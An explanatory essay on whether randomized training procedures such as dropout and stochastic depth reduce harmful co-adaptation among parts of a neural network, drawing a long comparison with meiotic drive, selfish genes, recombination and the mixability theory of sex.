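# Do randomizing training procedures suppress collusion among parts of a neural network?

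## What collusion inside a network could mean

Artificial neural networks underlie most of today's AI, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers train a network by adjusting its many internal numbers step by step until its answers fit a set of examples, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training often involves deliberate randomness. Some procedures randomly switch off components of the network or skip whole layers, and nearly all present the examples in random order. This randomness is usually meant to improve answers on new examples or to speed up training.

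Sexual reproduction randomly combines versions of genes in each offspring, and some evolutionary biologists think this randomness keeps most genes working for the good of the whole organism. By analogy, randomness in training might also keep the parts of a network from settling into arrangements that benefit a few parts, or the training score, but harm the network as a whole.

Switching off components at random should discourage them from relying on particular partners. Suppose a component is useful only when three others are working, and each of those is independently off half the time. All three are then on in one training step out of eight. With ten necessary partners, all are on in about one step in a thousand. In the other steps, the component is useful with other components or not at all, and training changes it accordingly. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation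 of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) expected each component to learn to detect something generally helpful, because it has to operate in an enormous variety of internal settings. They also noted a similarity to a theory about sex and genes.

That argument is about dependence on partners. "Collusion" can mean other things too, and the argument does not cover all of them equally well.

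### How a network learns

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a neural network as a function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them, which engineers build by composing simple layers. These numbers, called parameters, are mostly weights, which set how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network for images, where the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

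Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this is the loss. For a network that predicts house prices, the loss could be the squared difference between the predicted and the actual price, averaged over many houses. Gradient descent is the method that reduces it. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in that direction:

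w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. The slope for any one weight depends on the current values of the others, so each part of the network changes to suit the current state of the rest. This is enough to explain why the parts come to depend on each other.

Engineers train a network on a finite sample of the cases it will encounter. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a search for the network with the smallest average error on that sample. Some patterns in the sample are accidental, and a large network can fit those too. It then does well on the training examples but worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers detect overfitting by testing the network on examples they held back from training. Hinton and colleagues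 connect overfitting to dependence between units, which can be tuned to work well together on the training data but not on other data.

A subnetwork, in the deliberately loose sense used here, is any subset of a network's units, layers or weights. A network with only twenty units contains more than a million sets of units, and few of them have a function that a person could name. Whether "a part" of a network colludes therefore depends a good deal on which subset the question is about.

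The procedures in question introduce randomness at different places.

- **Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units at each training step and uses all of them afterwards. The chance that a unit stays on is the keep probability, q, and the dropout rate is 1 − q. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, found a q of 0.5 close to the best choice for a wide range of networks, except at the inputs, where a higher value works better.
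- **Stochastic depth** skips whole layers at random during training and uses the full depth afterwards. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced it as a way to train very deep networks, some with more than 1,200 layers.
- **Ensembling** combines several networks, usually by averaging their outputs. In independent training each member learns from its own error; in joint training all of them learn from the error of the average.
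- **Data shuffling** puts the training examples in a new random order, so that successive steps of gradient descent draw on different small batches.

Dropout and stochastic depth vary which parts of the network are present, while shuffling varies only the network's input, so the reasoning about absent partners does not directly apply to shuffling. An ensemble also normally trains and runs with all its members present, and its randomness comes from the starting weights and the batches.

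### Genes and their changing company

The comparison with heredity uses a few terms that the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) explains in its *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*. A locus is a position in the genome, and an allele is one of the versions of a gene that can occupy that position. Humans carry two alleles at most loci, one from each parent, and the two may be the same or different.

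Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It halves the number of chromosomes, so an egg or sperm cell receives only one of the two alleles at each locus. Normally each allele ends up in half of these cells, which is called fair segregation. During meiosis, paired chromosomes also exchange stretches of DNA. This exchange, called recombination, separates alleles that were on the same chromosome. Geneticists call loci linked when they are so close together that recombination seldom separates them.

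Chance thus affects an allele in two ways. Fair segregation gives it an even chance of reaching any particular egg or sperm cell, while recombination and the arrival of a second parent's genes at fertilisation change the alleles around it. Dropout most obviously resembles this change in the surrounding alleles. It is much less obvious what in a network would correspond to an allele being passed on.

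### Three meanings of collusion

The word "collusion", when applied to parts of a network, is shorthand for a pattern and its effects, like "selfish" when biologists apply it to genes. The parts do not make a secret agreement, which is what the word means in ordinary speech. Three such patterns matter for the comparison with genes.

Parts of a network are co-adapted when one is useful only if particular others are present. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives an example from handwritten digit recognition. One neuron becomes very good at detecting vertical lines, and a neighbouring neuron comes to depend heavily on it to recognise a "1". The two can work well together, but the neighbour is little use when the line detector is off.

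The arrangement in this example becomes more fragile as more people have to be there, though nothing in it is against the interest of the office. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with conspiracies, saying that ten plots of five people each are probably a better way to cause havoc than one plot of fifty. If, for illustration, each plotter independently has a 95 per cent chance of playing their part correctly, the plot of fifty succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. Each plot of five succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, so seven or eight of the ten would normally succeed.

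Learner collusion is a more specific term for when the members of a jointly trained ensemble shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that their errors cancel in the average. The name comes from *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023). Similarly, if one clock is ten minutes fast and another is ten minutes slow, their average gives the right time, but either clock alone is ten minutes out.

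Joint training permits this because it uses only the error of the average. If the right answer is 10 and two ensemble members both answer 10, the average is correct and its squared error is zero. If one answers 15 and the other 5, the average is still 10 and its error still zero, although each member has a squared error of 25. Joint training therefore does not correct the two members, whereas independent training would move each towards 10. Besides being fragile, the arrangement can perform poorly on new data, because errors that cancel on the training examples may not cancel on new ones. Jeffares and colleagues trace the poor test results of jointly trained ensembles to this.

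A selfish part is one that persists or gains influence even though it makes the whole perform worse. For example, an employee might win a promotion by secretly throwing away rivals' applications, leaving the firm with a worse manager. Genetics has many documented cases. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, define selfish genetic elements as DNA sequences that gain an advantage in transmission without benefiting their bearers, or even while harming them. These elements include meiotic drive alleles, which get into more than half of the working eggs or sperm. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe selfish elements as widespread across the tree of life. Biologists used to think of them as oddities.

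In a network, a selfish part would be a set of weights that training preserved or strengthened even though the network would perform better without it. This condition is hard to meet because gradient descent changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it tends to correct a harmful part wherever a small change would help. Anyone arguing that selfish parts exist would have to explain why training leaves them in place.

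Evidence about one of these patterns is not automatically evidence about another. Co-adaptation may be harmless, or simply how a competent network works. For example, a unit that recognises faces by combining edges is useless without the units that detect edges. Colluding learners are also co-adapted, since each one's error is tolerable only while the opposite error offsets it, but most parts that need each other have no opposed errors to cancel. Proof that dropout makes neurons less dependent on each other would therefore not show whether random removal stops ensemble members from drifting apart. The inference is even weaker for selfish parts. The employee who discards applications may depend on nobody, and a rota that put different colleagues in the office each day would make the firm less brittle without exposing the misconduct.

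### What would count as suppression

A test needs to compare networks of the same design, some trained with the random procedure and some without it, on data that neither group saw in training. Three results together would make a good case that the procedure suppresses harmful dependence.

If randomized training suppresses collusion, removing a part should do less damage, measured as the network's loss without the part minus its loss with it. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, tested an image-recognition network with 54 blocks of layers, 51 of them removable. When they skipped blocks after training, the version trained with stochastic depth kept much more of its accuracy than the version trained without it. With 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best and worst selections differed by almost 50 percentage points of accuracy, so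 an average over random removals can hide a few parts on which nearly everything depends. Low damage alone also doesn't show that collusion is absent, because a network with two copies of a tightly co-adapted group could lose either copy with little harm, while the parts within each copy would depend on each other as strongly as before.

Harmful correlation between parts should also fall. Mori and Mignacco (2025) calculate a simple case of this in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*. A network with two neurons learns to imitate a fixed network with one, from answers that contain random errors. Part of each learning neuron's weights then matches the target, and the rest is noise. Without dropout, both neurons learn from the same examples at every step and pick up similar noise, which adds up in the output. When dropout keeps each neuron with probability 0.68, each sometimes trains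 alone, so their noise becomes less alike and averaging removes part of it.

"Harmful" has to be defined for each case because the correlation between errors can be positive or negative. The two neurons harm the network by erring in the same direction, so their errors add up. Colluding learners err in opposite directions, which harms the ensemble because it depends on the errors cancelling. A procedure that merely pushed errors apart would help with the neurons but worsen the collusion among the learners. In both cases, the errors should be closer to independent.

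The whole network should perform no worse. Without this condition, suppression would be trivially easy, since a network whose parts all do nothing loses nothing when one is removed. The condition also matters for networks that do learn. In Mori and Mignacco's calculations, dropout left each neuron less well matched to the target because each had fewer training steps, but the network still improved because the neurons' greater independence outweighed that loss. The balance depended on how noisy the answers were. When the answers contained no errors, the best keep probability was close to 1, meaning almost no dropout. In a related case with several target neurons and small training steps, too low a keep probability prevented the learning neurons from specialising on different parts of the task.

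In the removal test, removing a useful partner hurts the network, but removing a selfish part, which makes the whole perform worse, should help it, at least once the remaining parts have had a chance to readjust. We can therefore learn very little about selfishness from finding that removals have become less damaging. The relevant evidence would be a part that ordinary training preserves or strengthens even though removing it improves the network, and that loses its influence when the same training includes the random procedure.

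## Fair segregation in meiosis and the genes that break it

Most genes cannot spread through a population while making their carriers less fertile, as selfish ones do, and the reason is fair segregation.

If an animal with two different alleles, A and a, at one locus leaves ten successful gametes (eggs or sperm), on average five carry A and five carry a. If A improves the animal's health so that it leaves twelve, the expected number carrying A rises to six, and if A harms the animal so that it leaves eight, the number falls to four. Because each allele can expect to be in half of the animal's successful gametes, either one can become more common, luck aside, only by making its carriers leave more of them.

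Meiotic drive breaks this connection. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, gives an example in which individuals without the A allele leave ten gametes, those with one copy leave nine, and those with two leave eight. Of the nine, six carry A and three carry a. While A is rare, nearly every copy is in an individual with only one, so it leaves six copies, whereas an a allele in an individual without A leaves five. A therefore grows by a fifth each generation, although carriers with one copy leave a tenth fewer gametes. Under fair segregation, each A would leave 4.5 copies and A would die out. With Okasha's numbers, an A allele leaves on average one more copy than an a allele at every frequency, so A spreads until everyone has two copies and leaves eight gametes instead of ten. His claim that the population settles at about 45 per cent A does not follow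 from these numbers.

The general condition is short. Let k be the fraction of a carrier's gametes that contain the driver, and c the fraction of fitness that the driver costs its carrier. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual leaves two successful gametes on average, one for each of its alleles at a locus. A carrier of the driver leaves 2(1 − c), and a fraction k of these contain the driver. A rare driver therefore spreads when

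2k(1 − c) > 1

Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, give an equivalent condition and credit it to the biologist Egbert Leigh. With fair segregation, k is one half and the left side is 1 − c, so any loss of fitness eliminates the allele. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the left side is 1.26, so while the driver is rare it grows by 26 per cent a generation, about tenfold in ten generations, even though its carriers lose 30 per cent of their fitness. A driver that got into every gamete could spread as long as its carriers lost less than half their fitness.

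Many drivers act in only one sex, so they spread less easily. If males pass the same driver to 90 per cent of their offspring but females pass it to the usual 50 per cent, the average k is 0.7. If the driver also reduces fitness by 30 per cent in both sexes, its frequency while rare is multiplied by 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 each generation, and it slowly disappears.

### Segregation Distorter and the t haplotype

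Segregation Distorter is a group of genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and it occurs in populations around the world. A male with one Segregation Distorter chromosome and one ordinary chromosome can pass the Segregation Distorter chromosome to nearly all of his offspring, because it kills sperm that carry the ordinary one.

The killer is a shortened extra copy of a gene called *RanGAP*, whose protein normally helps control what moves in and out of the cell nucleus. Its target is a stretch of repetitive DNA called *Responder*, elsewhere on the same chromosome. Chromosomes with fewer than about 100 copies of the repeat are resistant, those with roughly 300 to 1,500 are sensitive, and those with more than about 2,000 are extremely sensitive. Every Segregation Distorter chromosome carries both the killer and a resistant *Responder*, so it destroys sperm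 that carry the other chromosome but not sperm that carry the Segregation Distorter chromosome itself.

Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, deleted only the shortened killer gene from one version of this chromosome. Males then passed the chromosome to 54 per cent of their offspring, close to the fair 50 per cent, so the gene is essential to the drive. The testes of males with the intact version contained about half the normal amount of small RNA molecules derived from *Responder*. When the researchers made flies produce extra *Responder* RNA, the drive weakened. In a second version of the chromosome, they found no such shortage, and extra *Responder* RNA did not weaken the drive. The same killer gene apparently works differently in the two versions, and nobody yet knows exactly how it destroys sperm.

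The t haplotype is a set of alleles on chromosome 17 of the house mouse that offspring tend to inherit together. Males with one copy pass it to 90 to 100 per cent of their offspring. According to Presgraves and colleagues, it contains at least four driving loci, which appear to disturb a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. The cell makes the products of these loci before meiosis, so they can affect all the sperm that descend from it. But the haplotype also contains a version of the tail protein that resists the disturbance. This version appears late in sperm development and stays in the cell that made it, so only sperm with the t haplotype recover some of their ability to swim.

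Mice with two copies of the t haplotype die or are sterile, depending on the variant. This limits its spread. The share of mice that carry it varies by population, from none to about 30 per cent.

### Recombination as a defence

In both the fly and the mouse, the killer gains no advantage without the resistance, and recombination can separate the two because they are at different places on the chromosome.

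Suppose a male of an idealised species has the killer and the resistance on one chromosome and neither on the other. Recombination separates the two loci in a fraction r of his sperm, and every sperm cell without the resistance dies. Among the survivors, a fraction 1 − r carry the killer and a fraction r have the resistance alone. If the loci are close together and r is 1 per cent, 99 per cent of the surviving sperm carry the killer. If the loci are unlinked, r is one half, so half of the surviving sperm carry the killer, as they would under fair segregation, but the male has still lost half his sperm.

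Some of the sperm that die carry the killer but lack the resistance. The review *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* calls these "suicide" combinations. It also points out that the X and Y chromosomes do not recombine with each other in this way, so any killer on the X can act against any target on the Y without the risk of ending up on the same chromosome as its target. Drive by a sex chromosome causes a shortage of sons or daughters.

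Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, proposed that recombination exists partly because it breaks up drive systems. They assumed that new drive systems keep arising and reduce the fitness of the organisms that carry them. They showed that natural selection then favours genes that increase crossing over, the exchange behind recombination, because these genes tend to break up drive systems and so reduce the loss of fitness. Okasha describes a related benefit of crossing over, which applies to killer genes that act on the sister cell after a division. With enough crossing over, the sister cell is as likely as not to contain a copy of the same killer, so killing it brings no advantage.

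Known drivers can limit this scrambling through inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have broken out and rejoined back to front. In an animal with one inverted and one normal copy, the stretch hardly recombines. Most Segregation Distorter chromosomes have inversions, and the t haplotype has five. Presgraves and colleagues report that driving chromosomes in maize and in the mould *Neurospora* have acquired them too. An inversion that holds a killer and its resistance together spreads along with them, so drive favours inversions there, just as it favours crossing over elsewhere in the genome. In the long term this harms the driving chromosomes, which have accumulated many harmful mutations because natural selection removes them less effectively where recombination is rare.

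Other drivers need only a single gene. In the fungus *Podospora*, one gene of the *Spok* family produces both a poison that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that carry the gene. The *wtf* genes of fission yeast also combine poison and antidote at one locus, and they have been present in that group of yeasts for over 100 million years. Recombination can change the genes around such a driver, but the spores that inherit it still get both the poison and the antidote.

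### The parliament of genes

Any harm from a driver affects the whole organism, but only the driver and alleles close to it on the chromosome get the extra transmission. An allele on another chromosome is equally likely to enter a gamete with the driver or with the driver's alternative allele, so it gains nothing from drive, but it is passed on less often when its carriers lose fertility. Natural selection therefore favours alleles at unlinked loci that happen to suppress the driver.

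In the 1970s, Leigh compared this to a "parliament of genes" in which the many loci that only lose from drive outvote "cabals of a few". That is, mutations that block a driver can arise at a great many loci, and selection favours them at most of those loci because drive only harms the genes there.

In 1985 the mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel gave the argument stronger support. Earlier models had shown that fair segregation is unstable if the genes that modify it are linked to the locus they affect. An allele that lies near A and increases its transmission tends to be inherited with A, and so is also transmitted more often. Eshel showed that at unlinked loci, selection opposes modifiers that move segregation away from equal shares and favours those that move it back. In a species with many chromosomes, most of the genome is unlinked to any given locus, so Eshel's result seemed to explain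 why segregation is usually fair.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Distorter on the X* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y, so over 80 per cent of an affected male's offspring are daughters. According to Presgraves and colleagues, biologists rarely observe this excess of daughters because a gene on another chromosome, *Not much yang*, blocks *Distorter on the X*. *Not much yang* is an altered copy of the gene it blocks, and it produces small RNA molecules that match that gene's sequence and silence it.

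Eshel had assumed, as others had before, that a modifier changes segregation equally in males and females. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, reviewed the known cases of drive on chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes and found none in which this was true. They then dropped the assumption and analyzed the case where individuals with two different alleles are fitter than those with two of the same. If two of the fitter individuals mate under fair segregation, half of their offspring have two of the same allele and are less fit. If all sperm carried one allele and all eggs the other, every offspring would have two different alleles. Úbeda and Haig found that unlinked modifiers pushing segregation in this direction can invade a population with fair segregation.

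So selection on unlinked genes favours whatever segregation raises the population's average fitness, which is fair segregation in Eshel's model but not in some others. Even in those others, biased segregation is fairly hard to evolve. Unless it matters which parent an allele came from, a successful modifier has to bias sperm one way and eggs the other at the same time, and selection for it is weak at first.

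Resistance to a driver can also arise at the driver's own locus. Madgwick and Wolf describe an allele that produces the antidote but no poison. It survives the driver's poison and does no damage itself, so if resistance doesn't reduce fitness, the allele spreads and the driver becomes rarer. They treat this as a well-known result and cite, among other work, a model by Scott and West.

### Where suppression comes from

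If suppressors can spread both near the driver and far from it, the parliament may get credit for work that a few neighbouring genes do. Veller (2022), in *Mendel’s First Law*, compared the two with a model of a driving allele D and an ordinary allele d. When an individual has one of each, D enters a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of its gametes, so δ measures the strength of drive and is zero under fair segregation. Individuals with two copies of D have fitness 1 − s, and all others have fitness 1. If δ is smaller than s, the population settles at a stable mixture in which

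frequency of D: p = δ/s

mean fitness: 1 − p²s

Veller's main example has s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The drive is weak, with D in 52.5 per cent of the gametes instead of 50, but D's frequency still settles at 0.5. A quarter of the population then has two copies and loses a tenth of its fitness, which lowers mean fitness to 0.975.

Veller introduces one copy of a suppressor, M, into this population. M restores fair segregation and has no other effect. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance in their first few generations. A mutation with a small advantage survives with a probability of about twice that advantage, so Veller has to work out how large M's advantage is at different distances from D.

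If M arises right beside the drive locus, it stays with whichever allele it first appeared next to. With probability p this is D, and M is stuck with a costly allele that it has itself prevented from driving. That combination almost certainly dies out. With probability 1 − p it is d, and M's carriers never have two copies of D. Their fitness is 1 in a population that averages 1 − p²s, an advantage of about p²s. The overall chance that M establishes itself is therefore

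E(0) ≈ 2p²(1 − p)s

An unlinked M benefits less directly. In carriers of both D and d, it reduces the share of gametes that contain D, and so its own copies end up in slightly fewer offspring with D. Those offspring are less fit on average, because some of them also receive a D from the other parent. The effect builds up over a few generations to about double its value in a single one, and the result is

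E(½) ≈ 4p²(1 − p)δs

With Veller's numbers, the tightly linked suppressor has a one in 40 chance and the unlinked one has a one in 400 chance. The ratio of the unlinked chance to the linked one is 2δ, here one tenth. When M is loosely linked to the driver, with recombination fraction r, the chance is roughly 2p²(1 − p)sδ/r, so it falls as the distance between them grows.

In the model, s drops out of the ratio, so the driver's harm to fitness makes no difference, but stronger drive favours unlinked suppression. An unlinked M has an advantage only because suppression leaves it with fewer copies of D, and this reduction is larger when drive is stronger. Veller calls the absence of s surprising. A common view was that unlinked suppressors spread because they restore the population's fitness and linked ones because they escape being driven against. If so, a more harmful driver should favour unlinked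 suppression, and a stronger one should favour linked suppression.

Although each unlinked locus is a less likely source of a successful suppressor, there are usually many more of them. For a species with n chromosomes of equal length and no crossing over, Veller finds that suppression is more likely to come from an unlinked locus when

n > 1 + 1/(2δ)

At δ = 0.05 this requires more than 11 chromosomes. A driver that gets into every sperm cell but acts only in males has an average δ of 0.5, so three chromosomes are enough. Crossing over lowers the requirement further, because it leaves much of the driver's chromosome only loosely linked to it. Veller's simulations support the parliament-of-genes argument in most cases where suppression does not itself reduce fitness.

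They support it much less when suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness. In the example, the advantage of an unlinked suppressor is only 0.00125. If M reduced fitness by 0.2 per cent, it could not spread from an unlinked locus, though it could still spread from beside the driver, where its advantage is 0.025. Suppressors do reduce fitness in several known drive systems. Veller also assumes that suppressing mutations are equally likely everywhere in the genome, which is doubtful because the molecular mechanism of suppression often makes some locations more likely than others.

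Suppression also does not always evolve. Madgwick and Wolf give ages of over one million years for Segregation Distorter and over two million for the t haplotype. Despite extensive searches, biologists have not established that any suppressor of the t haplotype exists. Madgwick and Wolf suggest that some drivers persist because of when the killing happens. A cell that has not yet begun meiosis contains all of an animal's alleles, so a suppressor anywhere in the genome is in the same cell as the driver and can block it. After the first division, the two may be in different cells. They predict that an ancient driver acts from one of the two sister cells this division produces and kills the other. The evidence from mice fits this prediction poorly, because the t haplotype's damaging products appear before meiosis.

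### The veil of ignorance

Okasha compares fair segregation with a thought experiment about justice by the economist John Harsanyi. An observer has to rank possible societies without knowing which member he or she will be, and has an equal chance of being anyone. An observer who wants the highest expected well-being will rank the societies by average well-being, because that is what a random member can expect. Ignorance of one's own position, the "veil", therefore leads a self-interested observer to the same choice as an impartial one.

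In Okasha's version, the alleles at one locus take the place of the members of society, and the organism's gametes take the place of the goods they share. An allele's "preference" is shorthand for the outcome that natural selection would lead it to bring about. If an allele could determine the exact outcome, A would do better with two gametes, one carrying A and one carrying a, than with three that all carry a, although the organism does better with three. Under fair segregation, neither allele has this control. The expected number of copies of each allele is 1.5 with three gametes and one with two, so both alleles and the organism prefer three.

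The comparison is stronger for genes than for people. Critics of Harsanyi, including the economist Amartya Sen, objected that he had no good reason to compare one person's well-being with another's, or to assume that people should value a gamble at its average. With genes, we can count copies of alleles, and in a large population, where each organism's meiosis is a separate gamble, natural selection favours the higher average number of copies.

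Okasha notes that the veil doesn't require meiosis as it actually occurs. A single coin toss could decide whether all of an organism's gametes carry A or all carry a. Each allele's expected share would still be half, so the alignment would be just as good. Okasha does not know why a separate toss for each gamete evolved instead.

The biologist Mark Ridley had earlier identified recombination as the source of the veil, because it makes an allele's future partners unpredictable. Okasha disagrees, because Harsanyi's observer is uncertain about his or her own place, not about who the neighbours will be. Okasha seems right. It helps to separate three processes that discussions of genetic fairness often treat as one.

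- **The fair coin** decides which of the two alleles at a locus enters a gamete. This is what makes an allele's success depend on its carrier's.
- **The reshuffling of partners** decides which alleles at other loci go with it. It can break up a killer and its resistance, and so helps to keep the coin fair, but it does nothing against a driver that works alone.
- **Evolved suppression** restores the coin after a driver has biased it. This is natural selection acting on other genes over many generations, and the outcome depends on whether a suitable mutation happens to occur.

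Reshuffling may also favour alleles that work well with many different partners, a property called mixability, even when there is no meiotic drive to prevent.

### How common drive now appears

Presgraves and colleagues describe meiotic drivers as more common and widespread than anyone had supposed, with cases in virtually every major group of plants, fungi and animals that geneticists have studied closely in the laboratory. They expect to find many more, because drive is easy to miss. Geneticists noticed the classic examples because these skewed the sex ratio of offspring or happened to lie near a gene with a visible effect. A weak driver leaves little trace in an ordinary breeding experiment, and a suppressed driver leaves none. A driver that has already spread through a whole population also leaves no trace until a cross with another population brings it together with chromosomes that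 are still sensitive to it.

Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, list the prevalence of drive among the field's main open questions. They point out that weak drive is hard to detect in the laboratory but can still matter over evolutionary time. Segregation is fair at most loci in most of the sexual species where biologists have measured it, but there could still be a good deal of hidden conflict. Veller recalls that in 1982 the biologist Graham Bell entertained the idea that genomes might be full of distorting alleles that happen to balance each other out. If so, equal shares in the offspring would show only that no chromosome currently had a net advantage.

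Hidden drivers can also mislead experiments that test what a gene does by disabling it. Zanders (2022), in *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?*, describes a gene called *pha-1* in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which researchers first classified as essential for development. It is actually the antidote to a poison that a neighbouring gene produces. Mothers put the poison into their eggs, and offspring that do not inherit the antidote die. The two genes together form a selfish driver, but disabling only the antidote gene makes that gene look essential. A removal test on a neural network could go wrong in the same way if it removed one part of a harmful pair and left the other.

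## Selecting genes and neurons for working with random partners

Recombination affects which alleles succeed even in a species with no meiotic drive. It breaks up successful combinations of alleles, since each parent passes only half of its genes to any one offspring. Biologists long saw this as a problem, because they expected sex to make populations fitter. In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) argued that breaking up combinations is important because it leads natural selection to favour alleles that perform well in many different ones. They called this ability mixability. Theirs is the theory that Hinton and colleagues compared with switching off units at random.

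According to the Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010), the idea came from a puzzle in computer science. Genetic algorithms recombine candidate solutions, as sex recombines genes. Simulated annealing makes small random changes to a solution and mostly keeps the improvements, which is closer to asexual reproduction. Simulated annealing usually works better, yet almost all species reproduce sexually at least part of the time. Livnat and Papadimitriou concluded that sex is a mediocre way to find the best combination for a fixed problem and must be good at something else.

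### How the best pair can lose

Their model gives every possible combination of alleles, or genotype, a fixed fitness. In each generation individuals leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, and in the sexual version the alleles also recombine. The 2008 paper measures an allele's mixability by the plain average fitness of all the genotypes that contain it, however rare some of them are. For an allele Aᵢ of one gene, which can occur with any of m alleles of a second gene, this is

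μ(Aᵢ) = (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₘ) / m

where wᵢⱼ is the fitness of Aᵢ together with Bⱼ. The Simons Foundation's article illustrates the theory with these fitness values:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |

The best pairs are A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, but A1 does badly with B2, and A2 with B1. Neither A3 nor B3 is ever in a pair that scores 7, though they have the best averages.

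Suppose all nine genotypes start equally common. Without sex, each one copies itself. A1B1 multiplies by seven each generation and A3B3 by six, so after ten generations A1B1 is nearly five times as common as A3B3. In the long run A1B1 and A2B2 take over.

Suppose sex gives every allele a new random partner each generation. A1 then has an average fitness of 4 and A3 of 4.67, so A3's share rises from 33 to 37 per cent in one generation. B3 becomes more common at the same rate, so A3 is paired with it more often and its average fitness rises further. After ten generations, A3's share is about 85 per cent. The population ends up with a fitness of 6, although 7 was possible.

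This outcome depends on thorough shuffling. In a species with one copy of each gene, half the offspring get both alleles from the same parent, even if the two genes are unlinked. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives the standard equations for this case. Under these equations, with the values in the table, A1 and B1 stay together so often that A3 peaks at about 37 per cent after two generations and then declines. But A3 wins if the fitness differences shrink to a few per cent, because selection then builds up pairs more slowly than recombination separates them.

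The starting frequencies matter too. If A2 and B2 are absent and shuffling is complete, A1 beats A3 whenever A1 and B1 both start above 40 per cent, because A1 is then paired with its ideal partner often enough. Selection depends on how often an allele is paired with each partner, but the 2008 measure counts all possible partners equally. Vasylenko, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Sex*, describe an extreme case in which a rare allele does extremely well with one very common allele and badly with all others. The rare allele can rise from almost nothing to nearly half the population in one generation, although the common allele has the higher mixability.

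Livnat and colleagues found that sex favours mixability "in a highly robust manner" across their calculations. This finding applies to what they call the evolutionary transient, the period before a population reaches equilibrium. They think this period matters most in nature because the environment usually changes before equilibrium.

In simulations with more than two genes, the researchers also measured how well small groups of alleles performed with the rest of the genome. This performance rose with sexual reproduction as well. A pair of alleles that depend on each other can therefore spread, as long as the pair works well with many different partners.

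### Testing an allele on a sample of partners

A population contains a tiny fraction of the genotypes that its alleles could form. Twenty genes with two alleles each can form more than a million. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) compares the effect of sex to random assignment in an experiment. If an allele's partners are a random sample of all possible partners, its success with them is a good guide to its success with the rest.

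They simulated a single generation of 2,000 individuals with 12 genes, and gave one allele a slightly higher average fitness than its alternative across all 4,096 possible genotypes. The population began as two clones with no alleles in common. When the better allele's average fitness was 11 per cent higher, it became more common in 64 per cent of trials without recombination and in 99 per cent with free recombination. With an advantage of about 1 per cent, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent. Increasing the population size made the better allele more likely to spread only when there was recombination.

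Starting from two clones maximizes the contrast between sexual and asexual populations, because without recombination each allele is tried in only one genotype. An asexual population starting with thousands of random genotypes would do as well as a sexual one in the first generation, as the researchers acknowledge, and would fall behind only later. In a separate simulation that started with random genotypes, the sexual population's accuracy was about the same with 20 genes as with two, even though with 20 it tried only a small fraction of the possible genotypes.

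Random sampling also adds no information if each allele has the same effect in every combination, because one trial would then be enough. If fitness depended on the combination completely at random, an allele's performance with past partners would not predict its performance with new ones. The effect therefore matters only if genes interact in a fairly orderly way. Even then, it concerns new combinations of existing alleles, and the simulations did not cover partners that arise later by mutation.

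### Objections to the theory

Livnat and Papadimitriou later worked with Erick Chastain and Umesh Vazirani to describe sexual evolution as a repeated game. Each gene is a player, its alleles are the possible moves, and the frequency of an allele is the probability that the gene plays it. When fitness differences are small, an allele's frequency x changes as

x′ = x(1 + s·m) / (1 + s·m̄)

Here s sets the strength of selection, m is the allele's average performance with its current partners, and m̄ is the average of m over all alleles of that gene. The formula is the multiplicative weights algorithm, a machine learning method for shifting probability towards options that have done well. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) presents the formula as the clearest possible confirmation that selection under sex favours mixability. By then, "mixability"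 meant an average weighted by how common each partner is, so the confirmation does not apply directly to the 2008 measure.

Meir and Parkes showed that the match with the algorithm holds much more generally, including for strong selection, but they found two faults in the original argument. First, it assumed that alleles of different genes stay statistically independent, whereas selection can make them highly correlated, as it does with A1 and B1 above. Second, the game's inventors claimed that sexual evolution maximises a quantity combining past fitness with genetic diversity. Meir and Parkes showed that this follows whenever a population settles down, whatever state it settles into, so it is not evidence of a special benefit of sex.

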